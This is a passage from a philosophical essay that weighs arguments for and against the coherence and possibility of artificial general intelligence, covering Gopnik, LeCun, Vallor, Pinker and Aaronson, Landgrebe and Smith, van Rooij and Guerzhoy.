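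Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection to a single scale more exact. To give a system an overall score, somebody has to list the kinds of task, weight them and combine the results, and a different list or set of weights would be about as reasonable. Suppose that system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in planning, while system B scores 50 in both. If mathematics has weight w and planning has weight 1 − w, A's total is 20 + 70w and B's is 50. A scores higher whenever w is above 3/7, about 43 percent, and we can't determine from facts about A or B whether mathematics deserves 40 percent or 45. But a system C that scores 60 in both scores higher than B under any weights, so we can still make some comparisons without a single scale. We can also count how many kinds of task a system handles at a stated level without combining the scores, provided that we agree on the list.

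Gopnik bases her denial of general intelligence on trade-offs between abilities. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, she told Scientific American, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Her research borrows the distinction between exploring and exploiting from computer science. A diner who returns to her favourite restaurant exploits what she knows. If she keeps trying new places, she is exploring, and she will eat some bad meals but may find somewhere better. Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that the long human childhood evolved as a protected time for exploration, before adults have to get things done. In a later Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Transmission versus truth*, she adds old age, which she associates with caregiving and passing on culture. She contrasts this account with the idea of intelligence as "one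 magic thing" in Preposterous Universe's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*.

These trade-offs are good evidence against a single quantity that people have more or less of, but much weaker evidence against broad ability. A van is slower than a sports car and carries less than a lorry, but it can do a wider range of jobs than either. Gopnik's four-year-old, who explores widely and learns fast, seems to have plenty of general intelligence in the sense of a broad ability to learn.

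Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a position between Gopnik's and the view that general intelligence is a unified capacity. They doubt that it is one thing, but they keep the term for something that comes in degrees and varies along an enormous number of dimensions. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people aren't used to.

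Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, and the program may then mistake a strawberry for a poodle. Critics concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

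They conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't refute a machine's general intelligence and that a high IQ test score doesn't establish it. They apply this only to single tests and small groups of tests, so it doesn't make the claim immune to evidence. They also make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, which is that people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures.

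### Are people specialists?

LeCun disputes that human intelligence is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, considers two reasons for calling it general. The first is that the average educated adult can do many different things, and the second is that people as a species can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. The paper rejects both as circular because each defines "general" by what humans do and then uses humans as the example of it.

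Goldfeder and colleagues' favourite example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but a programmer can now write a stronger chess program fairly easily. The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying "Chess. We suck." He blamed our limited memory, which keeps us from searching far through the tree of possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite Moravec's paradox, that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, but can easily do some of the tasks we find hardest. They argue that evolution equipped people for survival in the physical world, and that our intelligence seems general to us only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

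The chess example shows how well people perform a task, though, and the question was how wide a range of tasks they can learn. People may well play chess badly by an absolute standard, but that doesn't mean they can learn only a few things. If anything, chess is a problem for the claim that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for, since they didn't evolve to play it. Hassabis made a similar point in his reply, saying it was amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

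His other argument is weaker. He wrote that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines (Turing's idealised computer), and that such systems could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. But an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. 4gravitons points out in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) that existing computers already have abilities of this sort, so the people pursuing AGI must want something else.

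Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and therefore handle only a "tiny sliver" of possible problems. Pictures made of 60 dots, each black or white, illustrate how small that sliver is. There are 2^60 such pictures, about 1.15 × 10^18, and 2^(1.15 × 10^18) ways to sort them into two piles. A brain that could store 10^15 bits (a round number for illustration) would have at most 2^(10^15) possible states, far too few for more than a vanishing fraction of those sorting rules. A machine with a million times as much memory could store any one of them, but could not do the same for pictures with 80 dots. Every finite system can handle almost none of the possible rules, so this measure can't distinguish a person from a pigeon. Nearly all of the rules are also patternless lists that nobody has a reason to learn. The argument does show that people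 aren't universal, but Hassabis had already granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree.

LeCun and his co-authors want the field to aim instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. If general intelligence means the ability to learn a wide range of tasks, this is an extremely demanding form of it under another name. They acknowledge that their proposal is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to his calling it general. They deny that the dispute is only about words, because researchers who think humans are general may try to copy humans and so aim too low. That is a fair criticism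 of some definitions of AGI, but it is no reason to think that generality doesn't exist.

The new term also shares a problem with the old one. Goldfeder and colleagues go through a list of AGI definitions and find each one infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They list the OpenAI charter's wording twice and find a different fault each time. Their own definition depends on which tasks have "utility", which they leave for others to settle. Two examiners who disagree about what is useful could time the same two machines and rank them in opposite orders.

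Evidence can bear on one claim by Goldfeder and colleagues, that a system made to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits this claim well. The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits it less well, because Alpöge found it with Claude, a general-purpose model. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for exceptions when a system has specialised parts. Large models may match specialists this way, but a system with many specialised parts can still be general as a whole, just as a hospital can treat most illnesses although each of its doctors treats only a few.

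### Phlogiston

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks scientists should give up the concept of general intelligence. In an October 2025 post, which 4gravitons reproduces, she compared it to phlogiston and the aether, calling it an outmoded concept that "does not refer to anything real". She wrote that a richer scientific frame can better explain whatever the concept once explained. In a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urged scientists to help delegitimise the concept in research and policy, as happened with phlogiston.

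Phlogiston was a supposed substance that made things burn. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory in the early eighteenth century from the ideas of Johann Joachim Becher. It held that burning wood releases phlogiston into the air, and that a metal loses its phlogiston when heating turns it to powder. Chemists then called this powder a calx and now call it an oxide. According to the theory, charcoal is rich in phlogiston, so heating the calx with charcoal puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. This matched what smelters saw in their furnaces. The theory also held that a candle under a jar goes out because the trapped air can absorb only so much phlogiston. It correctly treated burning, rusting and breathing as related processes.

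The best-known problem with phlogiston was that metals get heavier when they turn into calx, although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Some defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, and others that something heavier entered as it left. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained so little phlogiston that it could absorb a lot more. In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier studied the same gas and concluded that metals absorb it from the air when they form a calx. He named it oxygen. On his account, the calx is heavier than the metal by the weight of the oxygen it has absorbed.

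No single experiment forced chemists to choose. Priestley had helped to find the evidence, but he was still defending phlogiston shortly before he died in 1804. Most other chemists changed sides in the 1780s and 1790s, because Lavoisier's theory worked well with careful weighing, came with a clearer system of names and kept producing results. Lavoisier also complained that phlogiston had become so vague that its defenders could fit it to any observation. His own theory included an imaginary substance too. In 1789 he listed caloric, a weightless fluid of heat, among the elements, and physicists later abandoned it.

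The history shows that scientists can abandon a concept without first proving that it refers to nothing real, so it would be unreasonable to demand such a proof from Vallor. But chemists gave up phlogiston when they had oxygen to replace it. For the comparison to hold, general intelligence would need a replacement that serves its purposes better, including predicting how a system will do on unfamiliar tasks.

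In *75 Years of the Turing Test*, the blogger malm quotes Vallor's advice to stop asking whether the machine is intelligent and ask "what exactly does the machine do?" CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre, reports that an article in Science this August similarly argued against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. A list of what a machine can do is certainly more informative than the label "intelligent", but on its own it can't be used to predict performance on tasks that aren't on it. Lavoisier's theory, by contrast, let chemists predict the weight of a calx that nobody had weighed before. A theory of separate capabilities could allow similar predictions about machines if it specified which capabilities a new task requires and how they combine. At present, the phlogiston comparison rests partly on the expectation that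 somebody will produce such a theory.

The analogy with phlogiston works much better against the idea of a single inner power that produces broad ability than against general intelligence in the sense of breadth itself. Chemists proposed phlogiston, a hidden substance, to explain burning, and wood went on burning after they gave the idea up. Likewise, if psychologists one day explained all human learning by specialised mechanisms, people would still learn law, cooking and chess. This breadth is like the burning, the thing that needs explaining, so somebody who believes only in the breadth can concede the analogy to Vallor.

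The blogger Alexander Kruel made a related complaint in "The Futility of Intelligence", a post modelled on Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier attack on the word "emergence". Kruel argued that if someone says a system solved a problem by intelligence, we still know nothing about how it did so. That's true, but a word can help us predict without explaining anything. For example, if we know that a vase is fragile, we can predict that it will probably break if dropped, even though the word "fragile" doesn't explain why.

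4gravitons accepts Vallor's verdict on AGI as a scientific goal but rejects it for AGI as a product. This time it compares AGI to word processors. Processing words takes many different abilities, and people are still paid to do some of that work, but everyone knows what a word processor is, and it changed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly be a package that covers enough intellectual tasks for human intelligence to stop being economically viable. We could test this version by watching whom employers hire. It still raises a scientific question, because the post expects such a package on the grounds that many intellectual tasks "seem to come bundled together", and if they do, there should be an explanation of why.

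### Superpowers, square circles and computers

When Pinker called general intelligence meaningless in 2022, Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition. He instead gave the example of a superintelligent machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. If thinking is a kind of computation, a simulation of Einstein's brain running at that speed would be such a machine, and whether anyone can build one is an engineering question.

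Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing his views on quantum physics and his proposal for a world government. He added that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If the number doubles with every symbol in a theory, a searcher who is a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten symbols longer. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before anyone sped it up. That seems right, but Pinker's remark about Einstein's uneven judgement is still a reasonable objection to treating brilliance as an all-purpose quantity. It is a weak objection to breadth, since even bad ideas about world government require an ability to think about politics.

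Pinker made another comparison the following month, writing to Aaronson in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* that superintelligence is like "superpower". Anyone can list Superman's abilities and would recognise him if he turned up, but flight, X-ray vision and cold breath have no shared physiology, and the machines that fly or detect X-rays use unrelated technologies. Pinker said that being able to define, and even recognise, a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle didn't make any of them coherent, by which he meant physically realisable.

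Aaronson objected to the grouping. He calls a concept coherent if "we could recognize it if we saw it". By this test a perpetual motion machine is coherent, because we know what it would do even though it is presumably physically impossible, but a square circle is not. Pinker answered that he could just as easily claim to recognise a square circle, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and every point on it would be the same distance from the centre. Aaronson conceded that one might call this a coherent concept that nothing can logically satisfy. In practice, though, an employee whose boss wanted a square circle would have to ask what the boss meant. The boss could mean a circle in which distance is measured as a taxi covers it on a grid of streets, by adding the east–west part to the north–south part. The points at distance 1 from the centre then satisfy |x| + |y| = 1 and form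 a square standing on one corner.

Pinker had a point about Aaronson's test, because people can be wrong about what they would recognise. Well-informed people now disagree about whether the same AI models have general intelligence, so the term alone does poorly on the test. It does better once somebody specifies the tasks and the level of performance.

The exchange ran together three verdicts that call for different evidence.

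| Verdict | Example | What supports it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | A square circle, in ordinary geometry | The definition contradicts itself | Only a change in the meaning of the words |
| Impossible | A perpetual motion machine | It would break a well-tested law | A working machine |
| Not yet built | A general-purpose computer in 1850 | Nobody has made one | Making one |

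Pinker then restated his view, saying that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is a projection of our imagination. This view differs from all three verdicts and is compatible with a machine that does everything on the list by a variety of means.

In reply, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anybody would bundle such different abilities into one machine, as if a single superpower could enable them all. Aaronson thought the sceptic would have been right to warn engineers how hard each part would be, but wrong to conclude that the device made no sense.

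The example has some basis in history. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s, and Ada Lovelace suggested in 1843 that it might compose music. The abilities on the sceptic's list belonged together because engineers could turn each of them into a computation that a universal Turing machine can carry out. Superman's powers have no such connection. Intelligence is somewhere in between. Today's models learn prose, code and proofs by much the same training methods, which gives some reason to think that these abilities share a mechanism, but nobody has a theory of how far such methods extend. Until somebody does, people who compare general intelligence to a superpower or to a computer are mostly restating what they already believed.

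Pinker also mentioned the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. It is coherent and physically possible, but almost certainly nobody will ever make one, because it would be very hard to build and of dubious benefit. He expected something similar of machines that surpass people at "everything". That was a reasonable engineering forecast in 2022, though the benefits of general-purpose models look less dubious now that so many people use them. It doesn't support the stronger claim that such machines are impossible. Aaronson asked him how anyone who believes that people are physical systems could rule out a device that does everything important that people can do. To rule it out, Pinker would need a principle that excludes general intelligence in the way that the conservation of energy excludes perpetual motion, and he didn't offer one.

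## Attempts to rule out machine general intelligence by proof

Pinker compared superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine but named no law it would break. Other critics have tried to supply one. They need a proof because even if every machine so far has fallen short, the next one might succeed.

A theorem can cover machines that nobody has built. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If someone had such a predictor, they could use it to write a program D that takes another program's text as input, works out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the predictor can't exist, however fast computers become.

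A similar theorem about AGI would end much of the dispute if its definitions fitted real brains and machines. Two groups of researchers have offered such arguments. Unlike LeCun, both accept that people have general intelligence, but they deny that engineers can reproduce it.

### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They restated the argument in October 2026.

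1. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To match human intelligence, engineers would need a model of the human brain and nervous system that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
4. Nobody will ever be able to model a complex system well enough.
5. So no computer will ever match human general intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Simon's (2023) review of the book lists seven features of complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts over time, and the parts are of many kinds that interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it at once. It draws on a supply of energy, so it doesn't settle into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large later. It is also non-ergodic, the feature that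 gets the most attention in the restatement.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain non-ergodicity with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two factors average 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins half the time multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. If she starts with $100, she has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the expected average is about $13,150 because a few very lucky players raise it. In a non-ergodic process, an average across many cases can be a poor guide to what happens to one case over time.

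Landgrebe and Smith think this undermines machine learning. Engineers train a model f by reducing its average error on n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer to xᵢ is from the right answer yᵢ. Low error on the examples is a reason to expect low error later if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings never stop changing, so no set of past examples can adequately represent what comes next.

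The gamble doesn't support premise 4 by itself, because a few lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That's true, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. The argument about training doesn't prove failure either. When the distribution changes, low error in the past no longer guarantees low error in the future, but the error may still stay low. People often cope with a future that differs from the past they learned from.

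### The brain as a physical system

The obvious objection to these proofs is that brains are physical systems. If physical systems obey laws, and a computer can simulate anything that obeys those laws, then a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle behind the second premise in 1985. It holds that a universal computer, by which Deutsch meant a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system.

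Landgrebe and Smith call themselves strict materialists, and none of their three answers relies on a non-physical mind. First, Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics doesn't support it. Second, a simulation needs the right equations and the exact starting state. For a brain, that means measuring about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy with, which nobody can do. Third, even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a changing world and would not predict that world.

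The first answer is fair, since an argument that rests on a conjecture can't prove that AGI is possible. The second weakens their case. They write that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable "once known", only that nobody can obtain the necessary model. So the obstacle is in measurement and our knowledge of the brain, and whether people can overcome it is partly an empirical question. Yet they describe their conclusion as "modal and universal", covering every machine anyone could ever build.

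Their third answer doesn't seem to show that a simulated brain would lack intelligence. A living person also follows one path through a changing world and can't predict it. Landgrebe and Smith call people intelligent because they respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and a simulated brain that did the same would be intelligent by that standard.

The brain's origin also bears on premise 2. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, notes that evolution produced general reasoning through repeated mutation, in a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres that runs on 10 watts. Evolution did this without equations for the brain or any predictions. This shows that a process can produce general intelligence without first having a model of it, though it doesn't show that a computer program can have general intelligence, because evolution made organisms. Anyone defending premise 2 therefore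 has to explain why engineers must have a model when evolution didn't need one.

### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, attacks premise 4 more directly in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes an epistemic "cannot", meaning that no mathematical method known today can model complex systems, from a logical "cannot", meaning that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires the logical one, and they cite Turing's halting result as an example of what they mean by mathematical impossibility. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable derivation in the book, only evidence for the epistemic "cannot".

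Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. They say leading figures have ruled out such a revolution, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He seems right, because even great physicists' testimony can't prove that a branch of mathematics will never exist.

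Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport objects that well-established laws exclude perpetual motion, whereas AGI is at most so difficult that it might as well be impossible.

Rapaport also doubts that engineers need such a complete model. He compares the book's argument to saying that the moon can only be reached by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. The pilot of a hot-air balloon doesn't track the atoms of gas inside it, and trying to wouldn't improve the flight. Self-driving cars can be as safe as human drivers without being perfectly safe. Every model leaves things out, and Rapaport thinks a mind must too, because nobody could act while attending to everything.

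Simon makes a related point with hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers might need to match a particular person's brain in great detail to make a digital copy of that person, but to make an AGI they need only build a system with human-level intelligence, which need not resemble anyone in particular.

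Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They accept that people can build partial models of complex systems, such as language models, which mostly get syntax right. But they claim that no model can capture the total behaviour of a complex system, including the brain's cognitive abilities. AGI only requires a machine to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, not to reproduce everything a brain does, and no theorem shows how much of the brain's behaviour those tasks require. For now, the way to find out is to build partial models and see what they can do.

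Much of Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper criticizes the evidence from AI benchmarks, though they acknowledge that faulty benchmarks can't prove AGI impossible. They make one testable prediction, that evaluations with constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Six weeks later, Alpöge announced the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. That proof can't have been in Claude's training material. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a busy street, and that a mathematician guided the search. That would protect their general thesis, but the proof still counts strongly against the prediction as they worded it.

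### The argument from intractability

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues offer a theorem. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour exists in principle, but they claim that nobody can find one in a realistic amount of time.

A problem can be solvable in principle but take too long to solve in practice. One example is finding the secret key to a sealed box with a row of switches. For each setting of the switches, the box outputs yes or no by a rule that depends on the key, which has n binary digits. Anyone who guesses the key can quickly check the guess against some of the box's past outputs. But if the rule is a good cipher, there may be no way to find the key that is much faster than trying the 2ⁿ possible keys one by one. At a billion keys a second, trying every 30-digit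 key takes about a second, every 60-digit key about 37 years, and every 100-digit key about 40 trillion years.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A method that needed n³ steps would find the 100-digit key in a thousandth of a second at the same speed. *Intractable problems*, a University of Illinois course text, gives the similar example of guessing a password, which is easy to check but apparently hard to find. It adds that computer scientists assume such problems have no tractable solution, but don't know for sure. The theorem also depends on that assumption, which few experts doubt.

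van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without errors or bias in the data. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

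Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours that people might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 50 of them, a random choice is human-like 5 percent of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She needs only a non-negligible chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

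They prove it intractable by linking it to a problem about boxes like the one above. The problem is to tell which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does: either a short program predicts all of a box's answers, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved this problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that experts believe have none.

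Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could run it on a box's answers, test the resulting program on fresh answers, and repeat this enough times to rule out bad luck. She could then conclude that a short perfect program exists if any of her programs did clearly better than chance, and that none exists otherwise. This would give her a fast method for Hirahara's problem. On the usual assumption, no such method exists, so she can't have a fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

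van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. Companies that call AGI inevitable are claiming to have a method that can't exist, and any AI system that engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. Nor would it help to build the mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would be intractable. Van Rooij told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "onmogelijk", or impossible. The theorem is weaker than that. It concerns the lack of a fast and reliable method of finding a program, and the proof assumes that a suitable program could exist.

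### Which boxes does the theorem cover?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. He accepts that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples. But the proof works only if Ingenia's method must learn from any source that a computer can efficiently sample from, including ciphers. Ingenia set out to learn from one source, human behaviour, and nobody has shown that this source is hard to learn from.

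Suppose a second sealed box answers yes whenever more than half of its switches are on. A few hundred answers are enough to reveal the rule. The theorem shows that no fast method works on both this box and every cipher, but not whether human behaviour is more like the box or a cipher. Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regular patterns.

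He shows how much this matters by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so it would also show that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs, although programs learned to do this well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones. The same mistake is possible with SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard in general but quick to solve when each condition involves only two statements.

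Guerzhoy considers a possible defence of the theorem, that people can work through a cipher with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. Learning may become easy if the examples include the person's written steps. It may be impossible if they leave out both the steps and a secret key, but then the task is no longer interesting. We might add that another person couldn't predict the coded message either, and nobody would take that as evidence against her general intelligence.

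Real learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards some patterns over others. The networks that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited pictures. There may be no design that suits human behaviour in general, but that is an empirical question the proof doesn't address. This also undermines the claim of van Rooij and colleagues that Ingenia's ideal conditions make real engineering at least as hard as her problem. Perfect data makes her task easier, but she also has to cope with every possible source of that data, which makes it harder.

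Recent AI systems can't refute the theorem, because no experiment contradicts a valid proof, but they do bear on the conclusions drawn from it. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, but the GPT-4.5 replies that judges in San Diego took for a person's were not picked at random from all possible strings of text. Defenders can say that performance will collapse as situations become longer and more complicated. That may be so, but the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens, so no result at any given length would count against their claim.

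The theorem is also about human-like behavior, which doesn't matter for many purposes. A machine that finds a proof in a way no person would has still done the task, even though it isn't behaving like a human. Van Rooij and colleagues care about human-likeness because they want to understand human minds, and their warning against treating language models as theories of human thought could be sound even if the theorem has no bearing on AGI. The word "decoy" doesn't fit a proof that Lean has checked, because such a proof does prove its theorem.

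Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI is achievable, and he leaves open whether somebody could repair the argument. Anyone trying to do so would first have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove things about it. For a proof about AGI in the broader sense, they would also have to specify the tasks and the level of performance.

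## The view that science should leave it aside until it is detected

Someone can accept that nobody has proved AGI impossible and still hold the detection-first view, which is that scientists should leave general intelligence alone until there is plausible evidence that it exists.

1. Science studies only what observation can test.
2. No agreed test could show that general intelligence is present, or that it is absent.
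3. So general intelligence belongs outside science until plausible evidence of it appears.

The argument for waiting has a problem even if its premises are granted. If no test could ever show general intelligence, plausible evidence can't appear, and waiting for it means never studying the subject. If researchers just haven't agreed on a test yet, somebody has to devise one, and it is hard to see how they could do that without studying general intelligence.

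### Where the view appears

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the argument. Its parts appear in a psychology paper, some essays and a few forum threads, mostly by people making narrower points.

Moritz Heene, a psychologist in Munich, comes closest to stating this view as a general rule. In 2000 Nicholas Mackintosh wrote in *Nature* that experts on mental testing were united in their support of g, the idea of a single trait behind all test performance. Heene replied in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh* (2008) that before anyone describes the characteristics of a thing, "one must show that it really exists", and that otherwise it remains a myth. He was disputing g, not people's ability to learn widely.

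Heene's own account of the history counts against the detection-first view. He credits Spearman with a testable hypothesis about g, and calls that hypothesis "well defined and false". Spearman hadn't detected g beforehand. He described what it would have to be like and worked out what pattern test scores should show if it existed, but larger sets of tests didn't show that pattern. If Heene is right about that result, psychologists learned by studying Spearman's g that it doesn't exist.

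The argument about machines is clearest in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, a discussion on the forum Tildes of an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One contributor wrote that a smoke alarm can be wrong, but anyone can check for a fire. Similarly, the Wright brothers could tell when they had achieved mechanical flight because they knew what it was. AGI has no accepted test, so the contributor considered the claim that DeepMind has achieved it unfalsifiable. Even if one machine learned to spell, tie shoelaces and play a piano concerto, a critic could still demand another test, such as tying a knot in a cherry stem. In the contributor's view, asking how close we are to AGI is like asking about a flu vaccine before the germ theory of disease.

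Another contributor replied that this went too far, since everyone knew AlphaGo lacked AGI, as it could only play Go. The first contributor answered that it isn't enough to say what AGI isn't. That may be true of a definition, but a claim is falsifiable if some observations would contradict it, even if nobody knows what would verify it.

The vaccine example also weakens the contributor's argument. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, decades before the germ theory and about a century before anyone identified a virus. Even flight was less clear-cut than the contributor suggests. For years the Smithsonian Institution said that a machine built by Samuel Langley, its former head, was the first capable of carrying a person in sustained flight. It didn't retract this claim until 1942.

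The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen uses similar premises against the claim that AI might destroy humanity. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His argument is about what a very capable machine would do, so someone could agree with him and still want to measure how general today's machines are.

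Eric Holloway, a computer engineer at the Walter Bradley Center, comes closest to applying the whole argument to machines. In Mind Matters' *Current Artificial Intelligence Research Is Unscientific*, he wrote that much AI research assumes that the human mind can be reduced to a computer program. Nobody has tested this assumption, because the Turing test checks only whether a machine looks intelligent to the judges, so Holloway concluded that the research isn't scientific. I expect most engineers would be unconvinced, and rightly, because they can test whether a program that translates well can also prove theorems without taking a position on whether the mind is a program.

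Some writers recommend waiting for more practical reasons. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) questions whether anyone should, or could, define artificial intelligence at this stage, partly because neuroscience isn't advanced enough. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, was more worried about hype. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, he recalled media reports that a robot was self-aware because it had recognised itself in a mirror. He feared that companies would similarly claim to have reached AGI by redefining it, and in some cases he was content to leave such definitions "to the philosophers".

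The most widely read attack on the idea is probably Will Douglas Heaven's October 2025 essay in MIT Technology Review, "How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time". In the passages that Mind Matters' *At tech mag* quotes, Heaven objects that belief in AGI treats intelligence as a commodity that people can get more of with the right data or computing power. The comparison with conspiracy theories is mainly about the believers, who, according to Mind Matters' summary, ignore whatever counts against their belief. That may be true of some of them, but people can believe a testable claim for bad reasons. Heaven also asks in passing what happens if AI doesn't keep getting better, which is a testable question. So far it has kept getting better, though this doesn't show that intelligence is a commodity.

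### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) defend a milder proposal much more fully in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They object to making AGI the single goal of a whole field. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, several of which concern who sets the goals and whose values count. The two that bear most directly on scientific standing are "Supercharging Bad Science" and "Generality Debt".

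"Supercharging Bad Science" begins with the problem of vagueness. If researchers don't specify what they mean by AGI, no result can refute their claims about it, and nobody can check whether a test measures what they claim. Vagueness also makes it easier to confuse exploratory research, which looks for a hypothesis, with confirmatory research, which tests one they already had. Suppose a team tries a new model on 20 benchmarks and finds an improvement on three. Those results are useful for deciding where to look next. But if the team reports that they confirm progress towards AGI, it could hardly have failed to find confirmation, because it could have said the same about improvements on almost any three benchmarks.

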